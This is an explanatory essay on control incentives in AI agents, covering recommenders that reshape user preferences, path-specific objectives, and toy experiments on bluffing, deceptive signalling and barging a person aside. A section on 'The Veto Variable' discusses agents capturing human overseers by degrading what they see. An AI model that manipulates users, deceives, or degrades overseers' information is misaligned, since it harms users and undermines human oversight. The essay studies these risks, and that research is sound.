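# What is lost when AI agents have no incentive to influence their users

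## What a control incentive is, and why designers remove it

Many AI systems learn to choose whatever gets the highest score, and in systems that serve people, the score often depends on user actions such as clicking, buying or pressing "like". Such a system could raise its score by learning what its user likes and supplying more of it, or by changing what the user likes into something easier to supply. When changing the user's preferences would raise the score, AI safety researchers say the system has a control incentive over those preferences. They have also developed several designs in which changing the preferences doesn't raise the score. These designs have drawbacks, including some for the user.

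### A recommender that earns a point per click

The usual example is a program that picks posts for a social media feed. Such a program is called an agent, meaning a system that selects actions in pursuit of an objective. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, here which posts to show to which user. Its reward function scores outcomes, here with one point per click. Training adjusts the policy to collect more points.

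This reward function has no term for users' opinions, but opinions affect what people click, and the posts people read change their opinions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes a plausible way for this to go wrong. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

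A causal influence diagram is a graph of these dependencies, with a rectangle for each decision the agent makes, a diamond for each utility (the quantity the agent maximises), and plain nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before choosing. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. In the recommender's diagram, the decision is "posts to show" and the utility is "clicks". One arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on some posts more than others whatever their opinions. A second path runs from posts to "influenced user opinions" and from there to clicks.

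The control incentive lies in the second route. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, such as the user's opinions, and the other affects the world in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility, the agent has a control incentive on that variable.

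Carey's formal version runs as follows. Let $D$ be the decision, $W$ the variable and $U$ the utility. $W_d$ is the value $W$ would take if the agent made some alternative decision $d$, and $U_{W_d}$ is the utility that would follow if $W$ took that value while the agent's real decision kept all its other effects. There is a control incentive on $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{W_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D],$$

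where $\mathbf{pa}_D$ stands for what the agent observes before it decides. In words: give the user the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced, leave everything else alone, and see whether the expected number of clicks moves.

Often nobody has the numbers to check this, but the graph alone is still useful. A control incentive on a variable is possible only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to run his sprinkler. He has a control incentive on the greenness of his grass, but not on the weather. He would gain from controlling the weather, because it affects his grass, but no arrow leads to it from his sprinkler.

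Carey proves that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the path is missing, no model with that graph contains the incentive. Completeness means only that if the path is present, at least one model with that graph contains the incentive, though others may not. The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but a path shows only that one may exist, not how large it is.

### Cats and pandas

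Koen Holtman, who works on agents that plan with counterfactual models, devised a small numerical example. A recommender agent chooses a sequence of five posts to maximise the expected number of clicks. The link to each post appears under the one before it, and a user who does not click leaves the site.

The user clicks on any post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a post about pandas with probability 0.4, but once they do, their opinion of pandas changes and they click on every panda post after that.

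For five cat posts, the user reaches each link only by having clicked on all the earlier ones, so the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

If the agent shows five panda posts, the user leaves at once with probability 0.6 and clicks on all five with probability 0.4, so the expected number of clicks is $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$. The click-maximising agent therefore shows pandas. It accepts a lower chance of a click on the first link because that click changes the user, who then clicks on all the remaining links.

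Now suppose the designers score the agent by what the user's original taste would have produced. On that reckoning each panda post gets a click with probability 0.4, the fifth as much as the first, and five of them yield

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

| Sequence | Clicks the user would really give | Clicks predicted from original taste |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
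| Five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The second agent shows cats. It has no reason to put effort into changing the user, because its score doesn't count any resulting gain.

The same figures also illustrate Carey's definition. If the agent follows the optimal policy for real clicks, which is to show pandas, but the user has the taste that cat posts would have produced, expected clicks drop from 2.0 to 0.66. The two sides of the inequality differ, so the first agent has a control incentive on the user's taste.

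A path in the graph doesn't guarantee a control incentive. If a converted user in the example clicks on later panda posts with probability 0.45 instead of 1, showing pandas yields about 0.71 clicks on average, and cats are the better choice. Liking pandas doesn't change how often users click on cat posts, so the system has no incentive to influence their taste. The path is still there because posts still affect taste and taste can still affect clicks.

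The second agent's choice gets its operator 0.97 real clicks, slightly less than half of the 2.0 available. Most designers who remove a control incentive would call that the intended result. The example also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes the agent has an accurate model of what this user thought before seeing any recommendations. A real recommender has to estimate that from clicks, many of which came after earlier recommendations had already influenced the user.

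### Influence that no incentive explains

An agent without a control incentive can still change its user. If the chance of a click on the first panda post rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the rest of Holtman's set-up stays the same, an agent that scores by original taste predicts about 1.38 clicks for pandas and 0.97 for cats. It therefore shows pandas, and three users in five leave with a new taste, just as they would under an agent that was trying to change their taste. Carey describes the same possibility for video recommendations, where the persuasive videos may be the ones a user would have preferred to click on anyway. And if every post in a catalogue shifts opinions one way or another, the user's opinions will move whichever post the agent picks.

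This is side-effect influence, which the agent's actions cause even though its objective gives it no reason to. The researchers who introduced control incentives originally used only that term. Critics pointed out that a variable with no control incentive on it is not necessarily safe from the agent. The researchers agreed, so they changed the term to "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that it covers only influence that serves the agent as a means to its goal. "Control incentive" is still used as the short form.

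Carey has since added a concept that covers both kinds of influence. An agent has an "impact incentive" on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable, for whatever reason, more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test is easier to pass because the variable and the utility must both be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not be on a path from the decision to the utility. Cutting the arrow from opinions to clicks therefore removes the control incentive on opinions, but an impact incentive remains possible because the posts still affect both opinions and clicks.

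A more awkward difficulty is that whether a system has a control incentive can depend on who draws the diagram. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a common type of learning agent that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. One analyst may draw it as a single agent that maximises reward. The next state of the world then lies on the path from action to reward, and there may be a control incentive on it. Another analyst may draw only the part that picks the highest estimate. Because the estimate depends on the present state and the action, the next state is no longer on the path, and influence on it becomes a side effect. The machine behaves the same way under either diagram, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. Everitt and colleagues report a similar problem with actor-critic systems, in which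 one component chooses actions and another grades them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, yet it fails the single-agent definition. A claim that a design "has no control incentive" is therefore only as sound as the analyst's choice of what to count as the agent and its utility.

### Why designers remove it, and how

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that, on some subjects, nobody should want to specify a reward for giving users good preferences. Their main example is political views. There may be no defensible ranking of these views, and even if there were, few people would trust a recommender's developers to encode it. Political views are also vulnerable to harm from anything that deliberately tries to change them. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world with both properties "delicate", and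 would rather an agent had no systematic reason to influence it than a reason to push it in the right direction.

A second motive is to prevent manipulation. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues treat manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. By that definition, an agent that does not try to influence its user's preferences does not manipulate, because it lacks the intention. They add that it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative at all. The argument from incentives is about what a sufficiently capable agent would gain from influencing users, and a weak learner may never discover that gain.

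Both motives depend on an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues state openly. Removing the incentive makes the user safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be stable in this way, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. Proving that any given system is stable remains an open problem, and taste is not stable in the version of the panda example where the first click has probability 0.6.

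Designers have four main ways to go about the removal.

- They can freeze the user model, so that the agent's score comes from a prediction based on the opinions the user held before the agent acted.
- They can score by a counterfactual user, as Carey proposes, and reward the agent for the clicks this person would have given after viewing inert posts that leave opinions as they were.
- They can shorten the horizon, so that only the next click counts and a converted panda enthusiast is worth no more than anyone else.
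- They can penalise change, by subtracting from the reward according to how far the user's opinions have moved from some reference point.

The first two are what Farquhar and colleagues call path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. The other two leave some control incentive in place. Ward and colleagues observe that the incentive is present even in a single interaction, because people read a post before they decide whether to "like" it, and reading it can already influence them. Penalising change removes the reward for shifting opinions but creates another control incentive. The user's opinions now directly affect the agent's score, and as Carey notes, the agent gains by keeping them close to the reference point.

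Removing the incentive to influence users has two drawbacks. First, it does not separate manipulation from teaching and informing, which also change what people want and meet the same graphical test. Holtman's numbers, for example, do not show whether the new taste for pandas was a harmless discovery or a compulsion, and an agent that ignores changes of taste ignores both. Second, an agent that serves the user's present preferences without considering how they will change may start a course of action, then abandon or undo it when they change.

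The third drawback is that the agent has to predict the behaviour of a counterfactual user, who does not exist. If the data can't determine what that user would do, the agent may keep manipulating the real user or become erratic. The fourth is that an objective that ignores or penalises influence needs a baseline, which describes what the user would have been like without that influence. A user who sees nothing from the recommender still picks up opinions from friends, newspapers and advertisers, so whoever sets the baseline has to decide which of those influences to treat as the user's own.

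## Objectives that ignore effects through the user, and their measured cost

Freezing the user model and scoring by a counterfactual user are both path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues give a general formula for these objectives and test it on a toy puzzle and a simulated recommender. An agent with such an objective gives up any reward it could get only by changing the user, which ranges from almost none to all of the available reward, depending on the task.

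### How the objective works

The designers first split the state of the world into two parts. The delicate part, $Z$, contains whatever the agent should have no reason to steer, such as the user's preferences. The robust part, $S$, contains everything else. For a video recommender, $S$ might include the bandwidth the videos use, because the designers know what bandwidth costs and can include that cost in the reward.

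$Z$ can also be something other than preferences. The price of a share can be delicate for a trading agent, because moving it on purpose may be illegal market manipulation. The code that computes an agent's reward can be delicate too. Penalising the agent for tampering with that code may not work, because an agent that has rewritten the code may no longer receive the penalty.

Next, the designers choose a default action, $\bar a$, and estimate how the delicate state would develop after it. They then score each action $a$ that the agent might really take as if the delicate state had developed in that way, and let the action's other effects count as usual. The score is

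$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total reward, $\pi$ is the policy it expects to follow after this action, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the series of values that the delicate state would take after the default action, and $\epsilon$ stands for everything left to chance. The same $\epsilon$ applies to the real action and the default one, so the score considers both for the same user under the same chance events. The agent picks the action with the highest average score over all the values $\epsilon$ might take. The full definition also subtracts the reward that the default action would earn, but that amount is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

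In the causal influence diagram, the designers delete the arrows that lead into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the robust state. They delete the arrows from the robust state because the agent could otherwise influence the user's preferences indirectly, for example by keeping the user on the site for longer. With these arrows gone, no path runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the graphical test rules out a control incentive. The arrows are deleted only from the model that produces the score, and the agent's actions still affect the user in the real world. The recommender that showed cats instead of pandas worked this way, with the user's taste as $Z$.

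Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. The most principled, in their view, is to simulate what would happen to the delicate state under a trustworthy policy. Designers who can't do that can write a rule for how the state usually changes by itself, or hold it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the action the agent is about to take, or the control incentive returns. Choosing a default is also partly a value judgement.

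Several earlier proposals are special cases of the general formula. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a frozen user model, which holds the delicate state fixed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) dealt with agents that learn their reward function from a human while already acting on it, and that could gain by manipulating the human. Its remedy makes the reward function depend on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Another special case is "decoupled approval", in which the human rates a different action from the one the agent takes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of these methods depend on the delicate state being stable, which the earlier work had not acknowledged.

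### Barging past someone to reach the ice cream

In the toy puzzle, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it and blocks the agent. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which earns 0 and opens the short path.

An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path and then takes it, for a total reward of 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the score is computed as if the person stays on the path. The short path is then worth nothing whatever the agent does to the person, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

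Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent takes a random action one time in ten. To judge the results, they compared the reward each agent collected with what it would have collected if barging carried a penalty of 11. Such a penalty obviously belongs in the reward for this puzzle, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with the barging penalty |
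|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, random one time in ten | Takes the long path, or the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gives up nine-tenths of the available reward. Its designers wanted this because the reward function left out the person's welfare.

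In the last row, the gap between 1.43 and 0.9, divided by the penalty of 11, implies that the erratic agent pushes the person into the river in roughly one run out of twenty. It then finds the short path open and takes it, which is why it collects more on average than the agent that makes no mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues think designers would often want an agent to respond this way to the world as it finds it. A version that kept to the long path after an accident would do worse, even with the penalty included.

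But the agent has no reason to avoid the accident. Its score is calculated as if the person stays on the path, so pushing them makes no difference to it. With the payoffs given, the agent loses nothing even by barging deliberately, because barging earns 0 and the long path then earns 1, the same total as taking the long path at once. Only a penalty for delay, such as a discount on later rewards, breaks the tie.

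A small change to the puzzle makes the problem worse. Suppose the long path has a narrow lane worth 1, where the agent knocks the person into the river half the time, and a wide lane worth 0.99, where it never does. The path-specific agent takes the narrow lane because it is worth 0.01 more.

This indifference is deliberate. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and an agent shouldn't try to prevent that. This reasoning is more persuasive for opinions than for physical safety, since a clumsy agent with no incentive to protect a person on a riverbank could knock them into the water.

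### A simulated recommender

The larger experiment uses a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built to study how a recommender can acquire an incentive that its designers didn't intend. Each recommender learns only to predict the next click. A second procedure, population-based training, trains many recommenders side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A recommender whose users have become more predictable gets better results, so it is more likely to survive. Selection can therefore favour recommenders that change their users, even though none learns from anything beyond the next click.

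Krueger and colleagues found that recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner and that their users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

Context swapping is meant to remove the incentive to influence users. The recommenders rotate through separate copies of the environment, so if one makes its users more predictable, a competitor soon gets the benefit. The technique was first tested on very simple problems. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next turn, so an agent trained only on present reward should defect every time.

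Agents nearly always defected without population-based training. Adding it often led them to cooperate, because selection rewarded investment in the future. Context swapping brought cooperation back down to nearly the original level, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent.

Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons why context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. First, each recommender periodically returns to the same users, so it can still collect part of the benefit of having changed them. Second, the copies diverge, so they eventually stop showing what a recommender's current users would have been like without it.

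Farquhar and colleagues then tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it draws some users, and loyal types come up more often. The recommender chooses an article type for each user and earns 1 for a click. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in the type of article they were shown. Twenty recommenders ran for 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every ten steps.

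The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They altered only the score that decides which recommenders survive. Instead of using the preferences that users had at that point, they computed the score with one of three substitutes:

- the preferences that users started with
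- the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations
- the preferences given by a simple rule, under which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

In an experiment repeated with 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy and the rate of change in users' loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

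### Why slower drift is not safety

Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation users grow fonder of whatever they see, so any recommender changes their preferences, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing each user the same few topics. The path-specific objective removed only the drift that came from selection. Farquhar and colleagues also conclude that removing the incentive to change the simulated preferences does not protect them, because they are not stable.

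Real users could be unstable in a more worrying way. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a person who, given their present view of the world, would be most interested in content that would radicalise them, and a path-specific recommender would show it to them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) concludes that the usual definition of an incentive is too narrow. It describes an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent's behaviour may have large effects on people, but under the usual definition it has no control incentive and the effects are accidental. The paper adopts a broader definition of an incentive to influence, which covers this agent. Under that definition, a path-specific objective could no longer be said to have removed the incentive from the simulated recommender.

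The small loss of accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulation gave recommenders only a modest incentive to change users. Each recommender learned to predict one click at a time, and only the periodic selection favoured changing users. A recommender trained directly to maximise clicks over months could gain much more by changing its users, so it would lose more under a path-specific objective. In the panda example, where the agent plans five posts ahead, the loss is about half of all clicks.

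The drift in users' tastes probably also kept the loss small. Users in the simulation come to like what they see, which makes them easier to predict even when the recommender has no incentive to change them. The path-specific recommenders therefore still received much of the benefit of influence as a side effect. Users with more stable tastes would be safer, but the recommender would also benefit less from this side effect. So the experiment can't show that a path-specific objective loses little in the conditions where it is also safe.

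The researchers also couldn't measure whether users were better off. They could add a penalty for barging to the ice-cream puzzle and recalculate, but they offer no corrected reward for the recommender because, they say, they don't really understand what desirable behaviour towards user preferences would be.

### What designers need outside a simulation

In a simulation, researchers can read every user's preferences and compute what would have happened after a different recommendation. Designers of real systems can do neither, and even with unlimited data they could not read every user's preferences.

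Suppose an exciting video keeps someone on a site for another hour. The extra hour leads to more clicks and also changes the person's tastes. The video's score should include the first effect but not the second. To score the video, designers need to know how someone would click if they stayed for the hour but their tastes developed as if they had left. They can't observe this directly, because each person either stays or leaves.

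Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which implies that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects of this kind unless the effects last for only a single time step. For longer effects, designers need additional assumptions about how the real and hypothetical outcomes relate. They can build those assumptions into a simulation, but in the real world they have to argue that the assumptions hold. Weaker assumptions sometimes give upper and lower bounds on the effect instead of a single figure.

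If the estimate of the user's preferences is wrong, the agent still has no control incentive, because the estimated preferences don't depend on its action. But it optimises for a user who differs from the one the designers had in mind. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the absence of an incentive may mean little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for the user's preferences.

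Designers also have to observe the delicate state, at least in part. The simulation stores preferences as a table of ten user types by ten article types, but real beliefs and tastes are hard to measure and to separate from one another. Someone must also decide which of them are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

The first loss a company would notice is probably training data. Training a frozen user model requires clicks that earlier recommendations have not influenced. Carey and colleagues suggest either assuming that a user's response to each post is independent of the other posts, or learning from users who have each seen only one post.

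The assumption of independence can fail badly if the training data come from ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 people start the sequence of five panda posts. All of them see the first link, and 400 click on it. Those 400 acquire a taste for pandas, and they see and click on the other four links too. The records then contain 2,600 displayed links and 2,000 clicks, a click rate of 77%. A model that treats the posts as independent learns that rate, and an agent that relies on the model shows pandas because the rate for cats is only 50%. The agent has no control incentive, but it behaves as if it had one because its training data already include the effect of the influence.

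With one post per user, the model learns the correct rate of 40%. But it learns from only 1,000 of the 2,600 records, and the proportion would be far smaller on a service where people look at hundreds of posts. A recommender also learns individual tastes mainly from a person's earlier clicks, and a user who has seen only one post has none. The recommendations would probably get worse for both users and the company.

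*Agent Incentives* similarly suggests predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. A company could collect such data from a small group of users and apply the results to everyone else, but it would still have to guess how much each new user resembles that group.

### Few tests, and one that failed to inform

Direct tests of path-specific objectives are scarce. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports one on two small games, and there appears to be none from 2024 or later. Recent work is mostly theoretical. Carey's 2024 thesis, for example, includes no AI experiments, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) mentions path-specific objectives only as an application for its theory of intention. *MONA* (2025) describes a different method for removing incentives to control future states.

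Sahbane and colleagues' first game is about bluffing. One player, who is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, can defend or retreat. An opponent sees that move and wants to attack only a weak player. The first player earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent learns to defend every time, so the opponent takes it for strong even when it is weak.

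The researchers then removed the link from the agent's move to the opponent's decision during training. The agent had nothing to gain from bluffing, so it learned to retreat when weak. With the payoffs given, this honesty lowers its average reward only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, the agent knows a number (0, 1 or 2) and the other player has to bet on it. The agent can send a signal and earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more by misleading the other player into a particular wrong bet. All of its reward depends on what the other player does, so with that link removed it had nothing left to learn from. It neither deceived nor informed the other player, who could only guess among three numbers when an honest signal would have given the answer.

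Sahbane and colleagues had expected this, noting that the method prevents an agent from persuading, teaching or coordinating with a human as well as from deceiving one. They compare it with shielding, in which a monitor checks each policy during training and rejects the deceptive ones. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. The monitor could identify deceptive policies because it had a formal definition of deception and each game was small enough to check every possible situation. It also needed to start from a policy known to be safe. Designers have no comparable definition of a bad change in a user's political views.

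## Teaching and informing as changes to what users want

In Sahbane and colleagues' toy signalling game, removing the agent's incentive to deceive the other player also removed its reason to inform them. People want AI systems to inform, teach and advise them, and they could lose some of that help in the same way.

1. Good tutors, therapists and advisers change what people believe, enjoy and aim for.
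2. Part of the value of their help comes through those changes.
3. If an agent's score ignores everything that follows from such a change, the agent has no reason to bring the change about.
4. An agent of this kind will therefore give less of this help than it could.

The argument fits some kinds of help much better than others. Therapy fits it well, while school mathematics mostly escapes it.

### Trials of helpful influence

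Human teachers and therapists change people, and recent trials suggest that AI systems can too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

In 2025, Google and the maths-teaching company Eedi ran a randomised trial with 165 pupils. Some got help by chat from expert human tutors, while others chatted with LearnLM, an AI tutor. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a supervising human tutor reviewed LearnLM's replies, so the trial tested an AI and a human working together. On new problems from later topics, the pupils with the AI tutor had a success rate of 66.2%, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the registration of a larger follow-up, describes the first trial as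 exploratory and says the supervisors approved 76% of the AI's drafts without substantive edits. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second trial with four arms and 1,525 pupils at ten UK secondary schools over 12 weeks.

Most of this benefit would remain if the agent had no control incentive over preferences. Designers can reward correct answers and treat mathematical skill as part of the robust state, and only pupils' interest in mathematics as delicate. The agent would then have a reason to teach fractions but not to make pupils like them. That is still a loss if pupils keep studying mathematics after the exam because they like it.

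This solution is harder to apply to therapy, because treatment aims to change the patient's state of mind. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the Therabot users with depression had fallen by 51% on average. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it get no attention, but the result is at least evidence that such a chatbot can help. If designers had held the patients' thoughts and feelings fixed when scoring the chatbot, it would have received no credit for this improvement.

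An agent trained on what a user wants at the start might be rewarded for preventing those wants from changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a user, Charlie, who approves of some of his own unhealthy habits of thought. A therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of at the start and is then trained to maximise that approval over many conversations. The chatbot is likely to encourage the habits, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

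Conspiracy beliefs are closer to the political views that Farquhar and colleagues want agents to leave alone. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. The benefit, if there is one, is entirely the change in belief, which the participants had not asked for.

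### Lessons in place of pandas

Holtman's recommender shows how an objective can discourage teaching. Suppose the panda posts in the earlier example were short lessons in astronomy, which the user has never studied, and all the numbers stayed the same. Anyone who clicked on the first lesson would find they like astronomy and click on every later one.

The agents choose the same way as before. The one that counts real clicks offers astronomy, and the one that scores by the user's original taste offers cats. In the panda example, the second agent's choice seemed to protect the user from getting hooked, but here it makes them miss a subject they would have enjoyed.

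The result depends on how likely the user is to click the first lesson. If that chance is $p$ instead of 0.4, five lessons yield $5p$ real clicks on average, which is more than the 0.97 from cats when $p$ is above about 0.19. On the original-taste score, lessons beat cats only when $p$ is above 0.5.

| Chance of a click on the first lesson | Agent that counts real clicks | Agent that scores by original taste |
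|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | Cats | Cats |
| 0.19 to 0.5 | Lessons | Cats |
| Above 0.5 | Lessons | Lessons |

The two agents differ only in the middle row, which contains everyone affected when designers remove the incentive. These users lose out if the lessons are good for them, but they are protected if we switch the example back from astronomy to pandas and suppose that the new taste is a compulsion. The users who miss out on astronomy had little interest in it beforehand, and they often have the most to gain from a teacher.

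The causal influence diagram is the same whether the agent shows lessons or pandas. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes the general point with a dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP), a model in which the user's reward function can change and the agent can influence it. An agent can show conspiracy content to Bob, who rates it at −100 the first time. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later showing at 100. If the agent adds up the ratings as they arrive, its total is positive from the third showing onwards.

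Most readers will side with the original Bob. If the agent instead gets Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and later loves, many readers will side with the later Bob, even though the numbers are the same. The paper concludes that the mathematical structure of such a problem may not be enough to determine what the agent ought to do.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, finds the same gap in a different setting, where human overseers can stop an AI agent. Clark calls it trust when overseers use that power less because they have observed the agent's conduct accurately and are satisfied with it, and capture when they use it less because the agent has degraded their information, options or ability to coordinate.

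In Clark's diagram, the agent's policy determines its conduct, the overseers observe that conduct, and what they observe affects whether they intervene, which affects how much the agent achieves. This path runs through the observation and involves no deception, so the graphical test allows for a control incentive on the observation even if the agent cannot falsify it. Clark writes that the test is "satisfied for trust and capture alike".

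Clark's remedy is to remove the honest route from the diagram and check whether the agent could still gain by changing what the overseers see. The case is capture if it could, and trust if the agent would do just as well when the overseers are sure to see the truth. Clark acknowledges that the diagram assumes a channel for falsifying the observation, so someone has to establish separately that the channel exists and that the agent gains by using it. Clark also acknowledges that the check classes every drop in intervention as capture once the agent's conduct is too complex for the overseers to evaluate.

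Checking for accuracy would help with a tutor who lies, but it doesn't distinguish astronomy lessons from panda posts. Both may be accurate and still change the user's taste.

### Does learning change only beliefs?

A natural reply is that teaching and informing change a person's beliefs, and so what the person wants in a particular situation, but not the person's basic preferences. On this view, designers can count basic preferences as delicate without including beliefs, so the agent keeps its incentive to inform.

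The reply works well for a patient considering a harsh treatment. Suppose the patient values a cure at 10 and the suffering from the treatment at −3. They think the treatment has a 50% chance of working, so its expected value is $0.5 \times 10 - 3 = 2$, and they want it. The true chance is 10%, which makes the value $0.1 \times 10 - 3 = -2$. After learning the true chance, the patient refuses the treatment, though they care about survival and suffering exactly as much as before. Their preference about the treatment was a derived preference, one that follows from basic preferences and beliefs.

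An agent that freezes the patient's derived preference books the treatment, but one that freezes only the basic preferences and uses the true odds scores treatment at −2 and refusal at 0, so it gains by telling the patient the truth. Some patients also strongly prefer not to know, and the designers would have to include that preference.

To build the second agent, designers need to separate beliefs from preferences, which the usual ways of learning a reward function from human behaviour don't do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives examples of the resulting mistakes, such as inferring that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. A system trained this way learns a mixture of preferences, beliefs, moods and biases. Keeping that mixture fixed would also keep the patient's false belief about the odds.

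Someone who finds jazz tedious may come to love it after a course teaches them to hear what the players are doing. The economists Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that such a person's tastes have not changed. In their view, the person wanted to enjoy music all along and has become better at doing so, much as they might become better at cooking. If that is right, a music teacher changes a derived preference, and designers can let the agent do the same.

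But exempting changes to derived preferences allows too much. Someone who becomes a panda enthusiast can also be described as having always wanted to look at charming animals and having found a good source of them. Stigler and Becker applied their theory to addiction too, so this kind of description fits even the influences that designers most want to discourage. If every new taste is derived, the exemption covers getting users hooked as well as teaching them. If some new tastes are basic, designers need a way to tell which, and a record of the person's choices won't show them.

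In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known realistic example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, a person can't fully know what it will be like for them, and afterwards they may judge their whole life by different standards. An adviser who helps someone into such an experience can't give them the new knowledge without also changing their preferences. If designers treat those preferences as delicate, the agent gets no credit for anything that depends on them, however much the person later values the result.

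### Rewarding changes of belief

Leaving beliefs out of the delicate state also gives the agent an incentive to change them, including for the worse. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how this could happen. Its experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to move people towards a set position, and participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

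Information was the most effective means of persuasion. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, a technique from the psychology of persuasion, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

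These results strengthen the case that something is lost when the incentive is removed, because claims are what persuade people, and an agent with no reason to persuade has one less reason to supply them. But the claims were less accurate when the models supplied more of them. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one of the studies were 56% and 70%.

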